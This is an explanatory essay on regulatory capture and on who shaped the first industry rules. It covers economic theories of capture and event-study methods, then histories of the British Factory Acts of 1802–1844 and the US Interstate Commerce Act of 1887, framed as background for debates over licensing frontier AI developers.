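# Who wrote the first rules for factories, railroads, telegraphs and airlines, and what that shows about licensing frontier AI

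## How to tell whether an industry wrote its own rules

A new industry usually grows up under general law, such as the law of contract and of liability for accidents. Its first rules are the earliest statutes that apply to that industry in particular. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States wrote first rules for factories, railroads, telegraphs and airlines, and American lawmakers are now considering them for the developers of the most capable AI models. Incumbents, the firms already established in an industry when lawmakers make a rule for it, know the business better than the legislators do and care more about the outcome than almost any voter, so they tend to take part in the discussions. People have long suspected that incumbents use the opportunity to keep rivals out.

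Regulatory capture occurs when firms influence their own regulation so that it serves them and harms the public. It is hard to establish because an industry can support a rule and gain from it without having written it. Suppose a theater fire kills dozens of people and the legislature orders every theater to install sprinklers. A chain that already has sprinklers testifies in favor and gains when its competitors have to close for the work. The fire might well have led to the same law without the chain's support. Anyone who calls this capture has to show that the chain changed what the legislature did and that the change harmed the public.

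### Why a firm might welcome regulation

*The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the standard statement of the view that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler accepted that governments sometimes force regulation on an unwilling industry, but he treated this as the exception. He listed four things that industries seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers want the state to suppress margarine) and legally enforced price-fixing.

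Stigler's most important point for first rules is that an industry would rather have the government limit entry than give it cash. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. Established refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Politicians agree because the cost to each voter is too small to be worth fighting over, and the industry can repay them with votes and money.

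His best evidence concerned trucks, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler found higher weight limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so had less to fear from trucks) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A similar test on the licensing of occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, gave much weaker results, as Stigler acknowledged.

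Stigler mostly treated an industry as having a single interest, but firms within an industry often want different things. A firm can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it is profitable even if the rivals survive, because their higher costs lead them to produce less, which raises the price immediately. A compulsory product standard can raise rivals' costs while costing almost nothing to the firm that already meets it.

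In their model one dominant firm faces many small ones. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price it can charge, at its existing output, rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, m is the dominant firm's market share, and d and s measure how strongly buyers and small firms respond to price. The left side is the price rise. If buyers purchase the same amount at any price (d is zero), the price rises by the full increase in the small firms' costs. If buyers readily go elsewhere, the price barely rises and the dominant firm has to absorb its own cost increase.

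Many regulations impose a fixed yearly cost, which can benefit a large company because its smaller competitors have to spread the same cost over fewer sales. Suppose a factory makes 1 million lamps a year and competes with workshops that make 100,000 each. Lamps sell for $100, at which the workshops just break even. A new safety law then requires every maker to run a testing department that costs $1 million a year, whatever its output. This adds $1 to the cost of each factory lamp and $10 to the cost of each workshop lamp. The workshops now lose money, so some close, supply falls, and the price rises to $110, at which the remaining workshops break even again. If the factory still sells a million lamps, it takes in $10 million more and spends $1 million more. Its yearly profit rises by $9 million, even though it can truthfully say that the law raised its costs.

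The factory gains only if the price rises by more than $1, its own added cost per lamp. If foreign makers, whom the law does not reach, will sell any number of lamps at $100.50, the price cannot rise above that. The workshops close, and the factory takes in an extra $500,000 against its $1 million cost. The factory would also gain nothing if the law cost every maker $1 a lamp, since the price would rise by about $1.

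Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of the early theory dealt with costs that grow with output. A fixed cost affects prices more slowly. It doesn't change the cost of making one more lamp, so the price changes only when workshops close or would-be makers stay out.

Big firms do not always benefit most. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was typical because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

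Bruce Yandle, an economist who spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations, expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, gives his explanation. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors once a week. Yandle thought that profit-seekers do best where a real public concern exists and its "solution" happens to move money their way. The sincerity of a law's campaigners is therefore no evidence about who will profit from it, and finding a profit-seeker among its supporters does not show that the campaigners' concern is mistaken.

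### What would count as proof

All of these theories supply motives, and a motive is weak evidence. Two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too easily, and they ask for three things before anyone claims it:

- an account of what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be mistaken;
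- a shift in policy away from that and toward what the industry wanted;
- action by the industry, with the intention of producing the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler held that one should infer a law's real purpose from its effects, so whoever gained from it was probably whoever it was for. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, objected that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they had come to value the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but broad public support for the limits, or the general difficulty of changing any American regulation,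 could also explain why they stopped.

Carpenter and Moss admit that the standard will miss some real cases, because firms seldom write down an intention to harm the public. Failing to meet the standard leaves a case unproven but does not show that the firms were innocent.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. So a rule that an industry obtained entirely for its own ends can still be only weakly captured if it does enough good. Capture can also reduce regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they believe this has been the more common kind in recent decades.

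### Backing a mild law to avoid a harsh one

Firms also support laws to head off harsher ones, a reason that has little to do with rivals. Suppose a mild law would cost a company $1 million a year and a harsh one $5 million, and the company thinks the harsh law has a one in two chance of passing if the mild one doesn't. Without the mild law, its expected cost is $2.5 million a year, so it sincerely endorses the mild law, even though it would rather have no law at all.

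The classic document is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would serve as "a sort of protection against hasty and crude legislation hostile to railroad interests". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted the railroads would capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that they had.

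A firm that supports a rule to head off a stricter one may be better off than under the law it feared but worse off than under no law, and the public may lose the stronger protection it would otherwise have had. The timing of the support helps to tell the motives apart. A company that asked for regulation when no legislature was threatening any probably expected to gain from it, while one that began supporting regulation after a stricter bill had started to move was more likely limiting the damage.

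### What share prices can reveal

Where the firms have publicly traded shares, economists can estimate who expected to gain from a law by means of an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard procedure. The researcher picks the day on which news of the law arrived and calculates each firm's abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market's movement

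The predicted return is based on how the share moved relative to the market in the past, for example over the 120 trading days before the event. Suppose a share has typically moved 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of the news and the share rises 4 percent, the predicted rise is 1.2 percent and the abnormal return is the remaining 2.8 percent. On this reading, investors thought the law would make the firm 2.8 percent more valuable.

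The main weakness of this method is that a law's effect on share prices is hard to date. Legislatures debate laws for months or years, and investors adjust prices as the odds change. If a law would add 10 percent to a firm's value and investors already think it 80 percent likely to pass, the vote moves the share price by only about 2 percent. Studying a longer period captures more of the reaction but also more unrelated price movement. In one of MacKinlay's calculations, for 50 companies and a true effect of 1 percent, a test on daily prices detects the effect 94 percent of the time, and a test on monthly prices 12 percent of the time. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tried the method on twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that it had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, largely because investors had expected the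 formal announcements. Failing to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that a law had none, but a clear reaction is more informative. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found one to the American railroad law of 1887.

Even a clear share-price reaction to a new rule may have another cause, since new rules often follow a shock. In late 1973 the oil-exporting countries quadrupled the price of oil, and the US government responded with price controls. *Studying Firm-Specific Effects of Regulation with Stock Market Data* (Smith, Bradley and Jarrell, 1986) addresses the problem of separating the effects of these two events on oil companies' share prices. Market turbulence also distorts the prediction of how shares would have moved without the rule. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) reworks a study that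 had found large gains for firms with political connections to the incoming Treasury secretary in the 2008 financial crisis. The gains vanished when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared the firms with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked them closely beforehand. They still consider the usual method reliable over short periods when the timing of events is close to random, but the timing of laws seldom is.

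### Two kinds of license and five questions

Many first rules, and many of the proposals for AI, involve a license, which can mean two very different things. A safety license, such as a driving license, is available to anyone who meets a technical standard, with no limit on how many people or firms may hold one. An economic license is permission to sell in a market, and the regulator may refuse it to a competent applicant because it thinks there are already enough sellers. American trucking worked this way after the 1930s. By Stigler's figures, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though truckers filed about 43,000 new applications in that period and the freight they carried grew immensely.

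An economic license restricts entry by design. A safety license can do it by accident, or by an accident that somebody wanted, if the standard is expensive enough to meet. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose argument Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes, gives two American examples: the requirement that makers prove new drugs safe and effective, and the bank rules of 2010. Both may do good on balance. Large firms carry the costs of both far more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks left the business after 2010. So the type of license is only a first clue, and the same five questions apply to any rule of either type:

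1. Who asked for the rule? Petitions, testimony and their dates bear on this, including what each firm said before a stricter law was in prospect.
2. Who drafted it? A firm's draft matters most where the final text keeps the clauses that legislators or campaigners had opposed.
3. Who gained? Share prices help here, as do profits and market shares in later years, always measured against what would probably have happened otherwise.
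4. Did the public get the protection that the rule's supporters promised? Accident rates or prices may answer this, provided that someone enforced the rule.
5. Could new firms still enter? The number of applicants whom the regulator turned away is part of the answer. The firms that never applied are the harder part to count.

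## Factories: the British Factory Acts, 1802 to 1844

Britain's first cotton mills ran on water power, so their owners built them beside fast streams in the countryside, where few people lived. Many owners staffed them with children from town workhouses. Each parish had to support its own paupers and could bind a pauper child to an employer as an apprentice. The employer housed and fed the child and usually paid no wages. In 1796, after fevers had spread through the mills around Manchester, a local board of health asked for factory laws. In its resolutions, reprinted in *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911), the board condemned night work by children and counted on the support of the owners of the best-run mills.

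### Peel and Owen

Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and member of Parliament whose son later became prime minister, promoted the first Factory Act in 1802. It limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day, ended their night work by June 1804 and required employers to teach them reading, writing and arithmetic. Peel later explained that he had found gross mismanagement in his own factories and, having no time to put it right, had got an act of Parliament to do it for him. The bill met little or no opposition. Members of Parliament saw it as an addition to the Poor Law, since parishes were already responsible for these children.

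Peel's act was a poor way to burden his competitors, if that was his aim. It left enforcement to local magistrates, who were to appoint two visitors to inspect the mills. According to Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates appointed fewer visitors over time, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Peel was one of the few who kept registering. The act also limited the hours of apprentices only, and steam engines were making apprentices unnecessary. A steam mill could stand in a town, where children lived with their parents and worked for wages. The magistrates had no authority over these "free" children.

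Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mills in Scotland, wanted a law that covered his own mills. He employed no child under ten and had cut his working day in stages from 14 hours to 12, including an hour and a quarter for meals. He told a parliamentary committee led by Peel that his workers were healthier and wasted less time, and that he expected soon to produce yarn as cheaply as before. At a meeting Owen called in Glasgow, other manufacturers cheered his proposal to ask for an end to the duties on cotton but rejected his proposal for shorter hours.

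Owen drafted a bill that would have kept children under ten out of all textile mills with 20 or more workers, limited everyone under 18 to ten and a half hours a day apart from meals, and appointed paid inspectors. Peel took it up slowly, which gave the manufacturers time to organize, and they spent two sessions of Parliament disputing whether 14 or 15 hours of work a day harmed a child. Parliament passed a much weaker act in 1819. It applied only to cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, allowed everyone from nine to 15 to work up to 12 hours a day apart from meals, and left enforcement with the magistrates.

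Some owners wanted a law. Hutchins and Harrison conclude from evidence given to Parliament that a number of them would gladly have worked shorter hours but could not afford to while their neighbors worked longer ones. Such an owner gains from a rule that binds everyone, even if he has no wish to drive anyone out of business. The larger manufacturers seem to have had a less generous motive in 1831, when Parliament raised the protected age to 18. The new act required an owner whose machinery had run at night to prove that nobody under age had been working there. Hutchins and Harrison think the larger manufacturers asked for this clause. Public opinion was already pushing them toward a 12-hour day, and they apparently wanted to hold smaller firms to it.

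### The act of 1833

By then the mill workers had their own campaign. Their Short-Time Committees, allied with Tory reformers such as Richard Oastler and Lord Ashley, demanded a ten-hour day for everyone under 18. According to the history website The Peel Web, a parliamentary committee under the MP Michael Sadler reported in August 1832 that conditions in the mills were very poor, and it essentially supported the demand. Sadler lost his seat that December. Ashley reintroduced the ten-hours bill in 1833, against strong opposition, and the Whig government set up a royal commission to investigate again.

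The government then passed its own act, along the lines the commission had recommended. The *Factories Act 1833* was stricter than Ashley's bill about young children and more lenient about older ones. It covered nearly all textile mills that ran on steam or water. No child under nine could work, except in silk mills. Children under 13 could work up to nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, though this limit took effect in stages and reached 12-year-olds only in early 1836. Those aged 13 to 17 could work up to 12 hours a day and 69 a week. Nobody under 18 could work between half past eight in the evening and half past five in the morning. The act also required younger children to attend school, and it created four salaried inspectors, who could enter any mill whenever it was running.

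The act did not limit the hours of adults, but a mill could hardly run without children because each adult spinner relied on young assistants to join broken threads. An owner who wanted to keep running for 12 hours could hire children under 13 in relays or replace them with older children at higher wages.

### Marvel's argument: steam against water

In *Factory Regulation* (1977), the economist Howard Marvel proposed that the large textile manufacturers themselves wanted the 1833 act. The article is one of the best-known historical applications of the idea that a firm can gain from a rule that burdens its rivals more.

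Water mills slowed or stopped when their streams ran low in summer or flooded in winter. *From water to steam* (Malm, 2013) quotes Samuel Greg, the owner of the water-powered Quarry Bank mill in Cheshire, who reported in 1833 that he occasionally lost a day or more to floods and that in dry seasons the mill did only three quarters of its daily work for some weeks. Mill owners customarily sent the workers home and had them make up the time later by working an extra half hour, an hour or occasionally two hours a day. Steam engines ran in any weather, so steam mills had no lost time to make up.

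Water mills also depended more on children. Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) cites local figures for 1835 in which children's share of the workforce was 50 to 200 percent higher in water mills than in steam mills. Limits on children's hours and on night work therefore fell hardest on water mills. Marvel argued that water mills would have to cut output, which would raise the price of cloth and yarn and so increase steam mills' profits. Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), a historian's account of Marvel's article, quotes his view that the act's purpose was to raise the costs of "many of the smaller textile mills".

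Marvel attributed the timing of the factory act to the Reform Act of 1832, which redistributed seats in Parliament and widened the vote. Large textile manufacturers were among the new Whig members. In his view, the factory act passed because of the industry's new political power.

For evidence, he compared prosecutions under the act in Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, the centre of the cotton industry, between 1834 and 1836. Water-powered mills had more offences, and their owners were more likely to be prosecuted and received stiffer penalties.

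The commission had concluded that water mills deserved some relief, and the act gave them two concessions. They could exceed the legal limits by three hours a week until they had made up the lost time, provided they did so within six months. When drought or flood interrupted the daytime water supply, they could also employ those aged 13 to 17 at night, as long as nobody exceeded the daily maximum.

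The first concession, three extra hours a week, was worth much less than the old custom of two extra hours a day, six days a week. Suppose a mill with a 69-hour week lost a quarter of its running time during a four-week drought, or 69 hours in all. It would recover them in less than six weeks under the old custom, but would need 23 weeks under the concession. Another drought during those 23 weeks would leave it with hours it could never make up.

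### Why the case remains unproven

The prosecutions Marvel studied fit his theory, but they would fit equally well if Parliament had cared only about children. Leonard Horner, the most active of the inspectors, told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that he found the most violations in outlying mills on streams. The children there also seem to have needed the most protection. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes the small mills and the water mills as the worst in every respect, and attributes the worst treatment of children to men who worked irregular hours. A conscientious inspector would therefore have prosecuted the same mills that the owner of a steam mill would have wanted prosecuted. According to Jane Takes on History, Marvel was not certain whether the pattern of prosecutions was due to the political influence of the large mills or the number of offences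 at the small ones.

The government's behavior fits the theory less well. If steam owners had obtained the act to hurt their rivals, they should have wanted vigorous enforcement. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, finds that the Whigs, who had strong support from factory owners, were reluctant to pass the act and not especially keen to enforce it. There were four inspectors for 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. In 1836, when the limit reached 12-year-olds, the president of the Board of Trade, Poulett Thomson, introduced a bill to replace the act under pressure from manufacturers.

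The industry was also not neatly divided between large steam mills and small water mills. The Gregs, with five mills, were one of the largest cotton firms in Britain, and the Ashworth brothers near Bolton were major spinners of fine yarn. Both relied on water, and Malm shows that the two families led the opposition to factory legislation from the early 1830s to the early 1850s. They headed the associations of Lancashire cotton masters, negotiated with Parliament, lobbied the commissioners and wrote pamphlets. Their prominence supports Marvel's view that water mills had the most to lose. But if steam owners controlled the industry's politics, it is odd that they let the water mill owners they meant to harm speak for it. The Gregs had also owned two steam mills since 1826, one of them larger than Quarry Bank by 1832, so they opposed the legislation even though they would have received some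 of the gain that Marvel describes.

Malm adds that most steam owners opposed Ashley's ten-hours bill as firmly as the water owners did. Any who accepted the 1833 act may have done so only to avoid a harsher law. Ashley's bill would have limited assistants under 18 to ten hours a day, and the mills would probably have had to stop after ten hours too. The 1833 act let 13-year-olds work 12 hours.

### The adult spinners

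A rival explanation is that the workers led the campaign for shorter hours. Nassau Senior, an economist who accepted limits on children's hours but opposed any on adults', argued in an 1837 letter that adult spinners had started it to raise their own wages. He wrote that they knew Parliament would not restrict men's hours, so they publicized the ill treatment of children, hoping that a ten-hour limit for children would stop the whole mill after ten hours. The economists Anderson, Ekelund and Tollison revived this account in 1989. Özgür (2012) examines it in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*.

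Some of the evidence supports Senior. The Peel Web describes a resolution from the ten-hours movement whose aims included shorter hours and more employment for adults. Hutchins and Harrison, who sympathized with factory legislation, also thought the men wanted to limit children's labor because it competed with their own. William Cooke Taylor, a writer who favored the manufacturers, reported in 1844 that the unions expected a ten-hour day to require a fifth more factories. The arithmetic is correct, since a mill that runs ten hours instead of twelve produces a sixth less, and making up the difference takes a fifth more mills.

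Özgür raises two objections. Senior's own letter implies that the spinners were too weak to ask openly for what they wanted, and after the Reform Act six out of seven adult men still had no vote. The second objection is not decisive, because people without votes can frighten a government. Malm thinks popular unrest forced Parliament to limit hours in the first place.

A bigger problem for Senior's account is that the spinners did not get the law they wanted. The 1833 act did not limit their hours. As Senior noted, it cost them money, because children under 13 now earned less and the spinners had to pay higher wages to older assistants. A delegation of workers later visited Horner to ask for limits on adult hours. The spinners' self-interest helps explain the agitation, but not the act that Parliament passed in response.

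The economic historian Karl Polanyi suggested that landowners also had an interest in the law, because they resented the mill owners' campaign for cheap food. So many groups had something to gain from the law that we cannot identify who wrote it just by looking at who stood to gain.

### Inspectors, magistrates and fines

The new inspectors looked harmless. Horner, a geologist and the son of an Edinburgh linen merchant, got his post through the lord chancellor's patronage. A member of a Short-Time Committee dismissed two of the others as "a briefless lawyer" and "a broken down merchant". Each inspector was paid £1,000 a year and had to cover his own travel from it. In the early days, the inspectors routinely dined and stayed with mill owners. Cawood describes worse conduct among their deputies. One appeared to be pocketing fines, and Horner caught another taking money from mill owners.

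Horner moved from Scotland to Lancashire and set out to show that he was impartial. In June 1837 he prosecuted the Ashworths, who had a reputation as good employers, for many offences, including employing children without certificates of age. The Ashworths sat beside the magistrates in the courtroom. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three. The fine was 60 shillings, the minimum, plus 51 shillings in costs. A mill that saved two shillings a week on each of 50 underage children would recover the full 111 shillings in little more than a week.

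The magistrates were often mill owners. The 1831 act had barred owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from hearing factory cases, but the 1833 act repealed it. In 1840 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths again, this time with a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates acquitted the firm because it had not been "wilfully or grossly negligent" and fined the child's father 20 shillings. That year a parliamentary committee rebuked the Lancashire magistrates and called for a new bar on mill owners hearing factory cases.

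Conviction records from these years therefore reflect the magistrates' sympathies and each inspector's temperament as well as the mills' conduct. James Stuart, who succeeded Horner in Scotland, preferred private warnings to prosecution, so the low number of cases there is little evidence of how Scottish mills behaved. Historians have continued to argue over the record. Bartrip's *Success or failure* (1985) replied to A. E. Peacock's "The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts" (1984).

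Horner drew on his experience to draft the next major law, the 1844 act, which the home secretary, Sir James Graham, carried through Parliament. The act wrote the inspectors' own regulations into law, extended the limits on hours to adult women, and lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. In return, children aged eight to 12 could normally work only six and a half hours a day and had to spend three hours at school each working day.

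The owners still disliked the system. In 1855 they formed an association, with Henry Ashworth as president, and petitioned the home secretary to remove Horner from office, which he refused to do.

### Did children's work change?

Nardinelli's 1980 article challenged the belief that the acts ended child labor in the mills. He found that children's share of the workforce was already declining before 1833. Wages were rising, so fewer families needed a child's earnings, and new spinning machines needed fewer assistants. In a later summary, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4165* (2023), he concluded that the acts did not cause the long-term decline, though he accepted that they contributed to it.

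The move from water to steam accounted for part of the decline in child labor. Nardinelli estimated that in 1835 children made up about 14 percent of workers in steam mills and 21 percent in water mills. Malm believes factory legislation gradually drove out water power. If so, the acts also reduced child labor indirectly, by speeding up a change that was already under way.

The number of children in factories fell sharply once enforcement began, which Nardinelli dates to after the factory census of 1835. Taylor reported that Manchester's factories employed 21,977 children aged nine to 13 in May 1835 and 10,627 in February 1839. Part of that fall may have existed only on paper, because the act relied on a surgeon's judgment of whether a child looked old enough, and employers had an incentive to find a lenient surgeon. Taylor, who was hostile to the acts, complained that the dismissed children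 went into mines and other unhealthy work or became vagrants.

The most direct evidence comes from the mills' records. In *Child labour and industrialization*, You and Tertzakian (2025) took children's names from age certificates and school attendance records at Quarry Bank and the Strutt family's Derbyshire mills, and looked for the same children in the 1851 census. They found that the census had missed about a third of children's factory employment. They conclude that neither the early acts nor new technology reduced that employment quickly or effectively, and that children remained valuable to the mills until at least the middle of the century. Both firms were larger than usual. You and Tertzakian argue that this does not affect their estimate of what the census missed, though it does mean that the proportion of children at these firms may not be typical.

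The acts' clearest effect on young children was to shorten their day and send them to school for part of it. Nardinelli went further, treating child labor as families' sensible response to the Industrial Revolution. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, questions whether a model of free individual choice can describe the decisions that sent young children into such workplaces.

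### The five questions

Doctors and Peel asked for the first act, Owen for the second, and workers and Tory reformers for more regulation in the 1830s. Most mill owners opposed legislation throughout. The best evidence that some of them wanted it for competitive reasons is the night-work clause of 1831.

Peel and Owen were both mill owners, but Owen's text lost its strongest provisions because other owners resisted it. By the 1830s, people outside the industry did most of the drafting. A royal commission shaped the 1833 act, and an inspector wrote the 1844 one. In those years the industry obtained concessions for water mills and permission to work 13-year-olds 12 hours a day.

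Owners of steam mills probably gained relative to owners of water mills, but it is doubtful that they gained outright, because prices may not have stayed up for long. Steam capacity in the cotton mills of Lancashire and Cheshire grew by 62 percent between 1835 and 1838, so new production could soon have replaced whatever output the water mills lost.

Children received part of the protection reformers had promised, and received it late. The rules were barely enforced for the first 31 years. After 1833 they had some effect in textile mills, but most other industries could still employ children as they liked.

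New firms could still enter the industry, since none of the acts required a license or limited the number of mills. Factory building boomed in the mid-1830s for the first time in a decade. The acts made a new water mill a worse investment, but anyone who could afford a steam engine could open a mill in a town.

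## Railroads: the US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

Most British mill owners fought the Factory Acts, but some American railroad executives asked Congress to regulate their industry. Historians and economists have argued for sixty years over whether the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 was the railroads' own law. The act was the first to put an industry under a federal regulatory agency, and Congress later copied parts of it for trucking, airlines and several other industries. The first railroad rules were state laws, though, and the railroads fought those from the start.

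### The state laws of the 1870s

Railroads spread across the American interior between 1840 and 1890 with a great deal of public help. Congress gave away land, states chose the routes, and towns offered competing subsidies to get a line. Most rural towns got only one. Rates between Chicago and the Atlantic ports were low because several railroads competed with one another and, when the waterways were open, with barges. A farmer in a town with one railroad could pay more to send grain a short distance than a city merchant paid to send it much farther over the same track.

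States had written maximum rates into many railroads' charters, but costs fell so much in the 1860s that the limits stopped mattering. Farmers had also been able to sue in county court over unfair rates. From 1863 on, Congress and the Supreme Court moved nearly all such cases into federal courts, which were farther away and had judges less likely to sympathize with farmers. Many farmers joined the Grange, a social and educational society that turned to politics in the late 1860s. In 1873 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, most of which set maximum rates and limited price discrimination.

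Illinois had prepared the ground with a new constitution in 1870. One article ordered the legislature to set reasonable maximum rates, and citizens voted on it separately from the rest. Kanazawa and Noll (1994), in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, used the county returns to work out what the voters expected regulation to do. They considered three possibilities:

- If voters thought regulation would help the railroads to act as a cartel, every community should have opposed it.
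- If voters thought it would bring rates down to a competitive level, towns with one railroad should have supported it most, and towns with many should have been mildly against it.
- If voters thought it would push rates so low that investors lost their money, every place with a railroad should have supported it. Places still waiting for one should have opposed it, since nobody would build there.

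The article won at least two thirds of the vote in every county, so few people can have expected a cartel. Kanazawa and Noll estimate that support rose with the amount of track, from 78 percent in an otherwise average county with no railroad to 90 percent in one with as much track as the best-served county. Some voters evidently believed the railroads' warning that regulation would stop construction. Support was unusually high in counties with several railroads, which suggests that some people hoped for very low rates at the investors' expense. Kanazawa and Noll still conclude that most voters expected lower rates and continued building, because even the counties without railroads voted heavily in favor.

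The railroads had more influence over the delegates who wrote the constitution. About a quarter of them voted to remove the instruction to set maximum rates, although large majorities in their districts later approved it. Kanazawa and Noll estimate that a Democratic delegate had a 9 percent chance of voting to keep the instruction if his district had no railroad, and a 96 percent chance if he came from the district with the best rail service.

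After the Granger laws passed, the railroads challenged them in court and lobbied for repeal. By the late 1870s legislators had repealed or gutted them everywhere except Illinois. The railroads' prediction that the laws would hurt construction proved mostly wrong. Kanazawa and Noll cite figures that Charles Detrick compiled in 1903. In 1874 and 1875, when all four states had Granger laws, track in those states grew by 6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent in four similar neighboring states and 5.5 percent nationwide. Minnesota was the exception. Its track grew by 79 percent between 1871 and 1873 but by only 2.1 percent while its law was in force.

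The Illinois railroad commission noticed in 1871 that railroads had reasons to build that were unrelated to regulation. Towns' subsidy offers were about to lapse, and the older railroads were hurrying to fill what they called their "legitimate territory" before competitors did. They were keeping rivals out by laying track, without help from the law.

The Supreme Court upheld the state laws in 1877, in *Munn v. Illinois* and several railroad cases decided with it. In October 1886 it reversed much of that, ruling in a case about the Wabash railroad that a state could not regulate the price of any part of a journey that crossed a state line. This left much of the traffic that farmers complained about without a regulator.

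### Why railroads formed pools, and why the pools collapsed

The railroads had a complaint of their own, about one another. Kanazawa and Noll write a railroad's yearly cost as

C(q) = F + m × q

F is the cost of track and terminals, which a railroad has to pay even if no trains run, m is the cost of carrying one more ton, and q is the number of tons. Any rate above m helps cover F, so a railroad with half-empty trains gains by cutting its rate to win freight.

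Suppose two railroads between Chicago and New York each carry 500,000 tons of freight a year. Each has fixed costs of $3 million a year and spends another $2 to carry each ton. At a rate of $8 a ton, each earns $6 a ton toward its fixed costs, which is just enough to cover them. Then one railroad secretly drops its rate to $7 and wins 300,000 tons from the other. It now makes a profit of $1 million, while its rival loses $1.8 million. The rival matches the cut, and both lose $500,000. Each still has a reason to keep cutting until the rate approaches $2, where neither earns anything toward its fixed costs.

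To prevent such wars, railroads formed pools, agreements to divide traffic or revenue so that none gained by cutting its rates. In the example, a pool would entitle each railroad to half the freight, and a railroad that carried more would hand over what it earned on the excess. The railroad that carried 800,000 tons would owe $1.5 million and end up $500,000 short of its fixed costs. The railroads from Chicago to the East pooled their traffic under a Joint Executive Committee. The lines across Iowa and the southern railroads each had a pool too.

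A pool depended on its members to pay what they owed, but courts would not enforce the agreements, so a member with a large bill could leave. Members also cheated by paying favored shippers secret refunds, called rebates, that did not appear in their published rates. A pool that kept rates high attracted new lines, whose owners demanded a share. Price wars repeatedly interrupted the eastern and western pools, and only the southern one held together well.

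Albert Fink, who had organized the southern pool and later managed the eastern one, wanted the government to provide the enforcement that the pools lacked. According to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, he told the Senate in 1879 that Congress should outlaw rebates, make railroads publish their rates, and legalize pools under a federal railroad commission that would enforce them.

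### Two bills and a compromise

Congress considered more than 150 railroad bills over nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. By 1886 the two main bills were one in the House and one in the Senate. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat who had been postmaster general of the Confederacy, managed the House bill. Shelby Cullom, a Republican senator from Illinois, led a committee that held hearings in 1885 and then wrote the Senate bill. They differed on the points the railroads cared about most.

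| | Reagan's House bill | Cullom's Senate bill | The act of 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging more for a short haul than for a longer one that includes it | Banned | Banned, with exceptions | Banned in "substantially similar circumstances", with exemptions available |
| Pools | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| Enforcement | The courts | A commission | A commission, with the courts behind it |

Railroads disliked the first two bans and preferred a commission to fixed rules that any shipper could enforce in court. On July 30, 1886, the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 votes to 104. The two chambers then negotiated a compromise, which the House approved in January 1887 by 219 votes to 41, according to Voteview's *49th Congress > House > Vote 239*. The president signed it on February 4.

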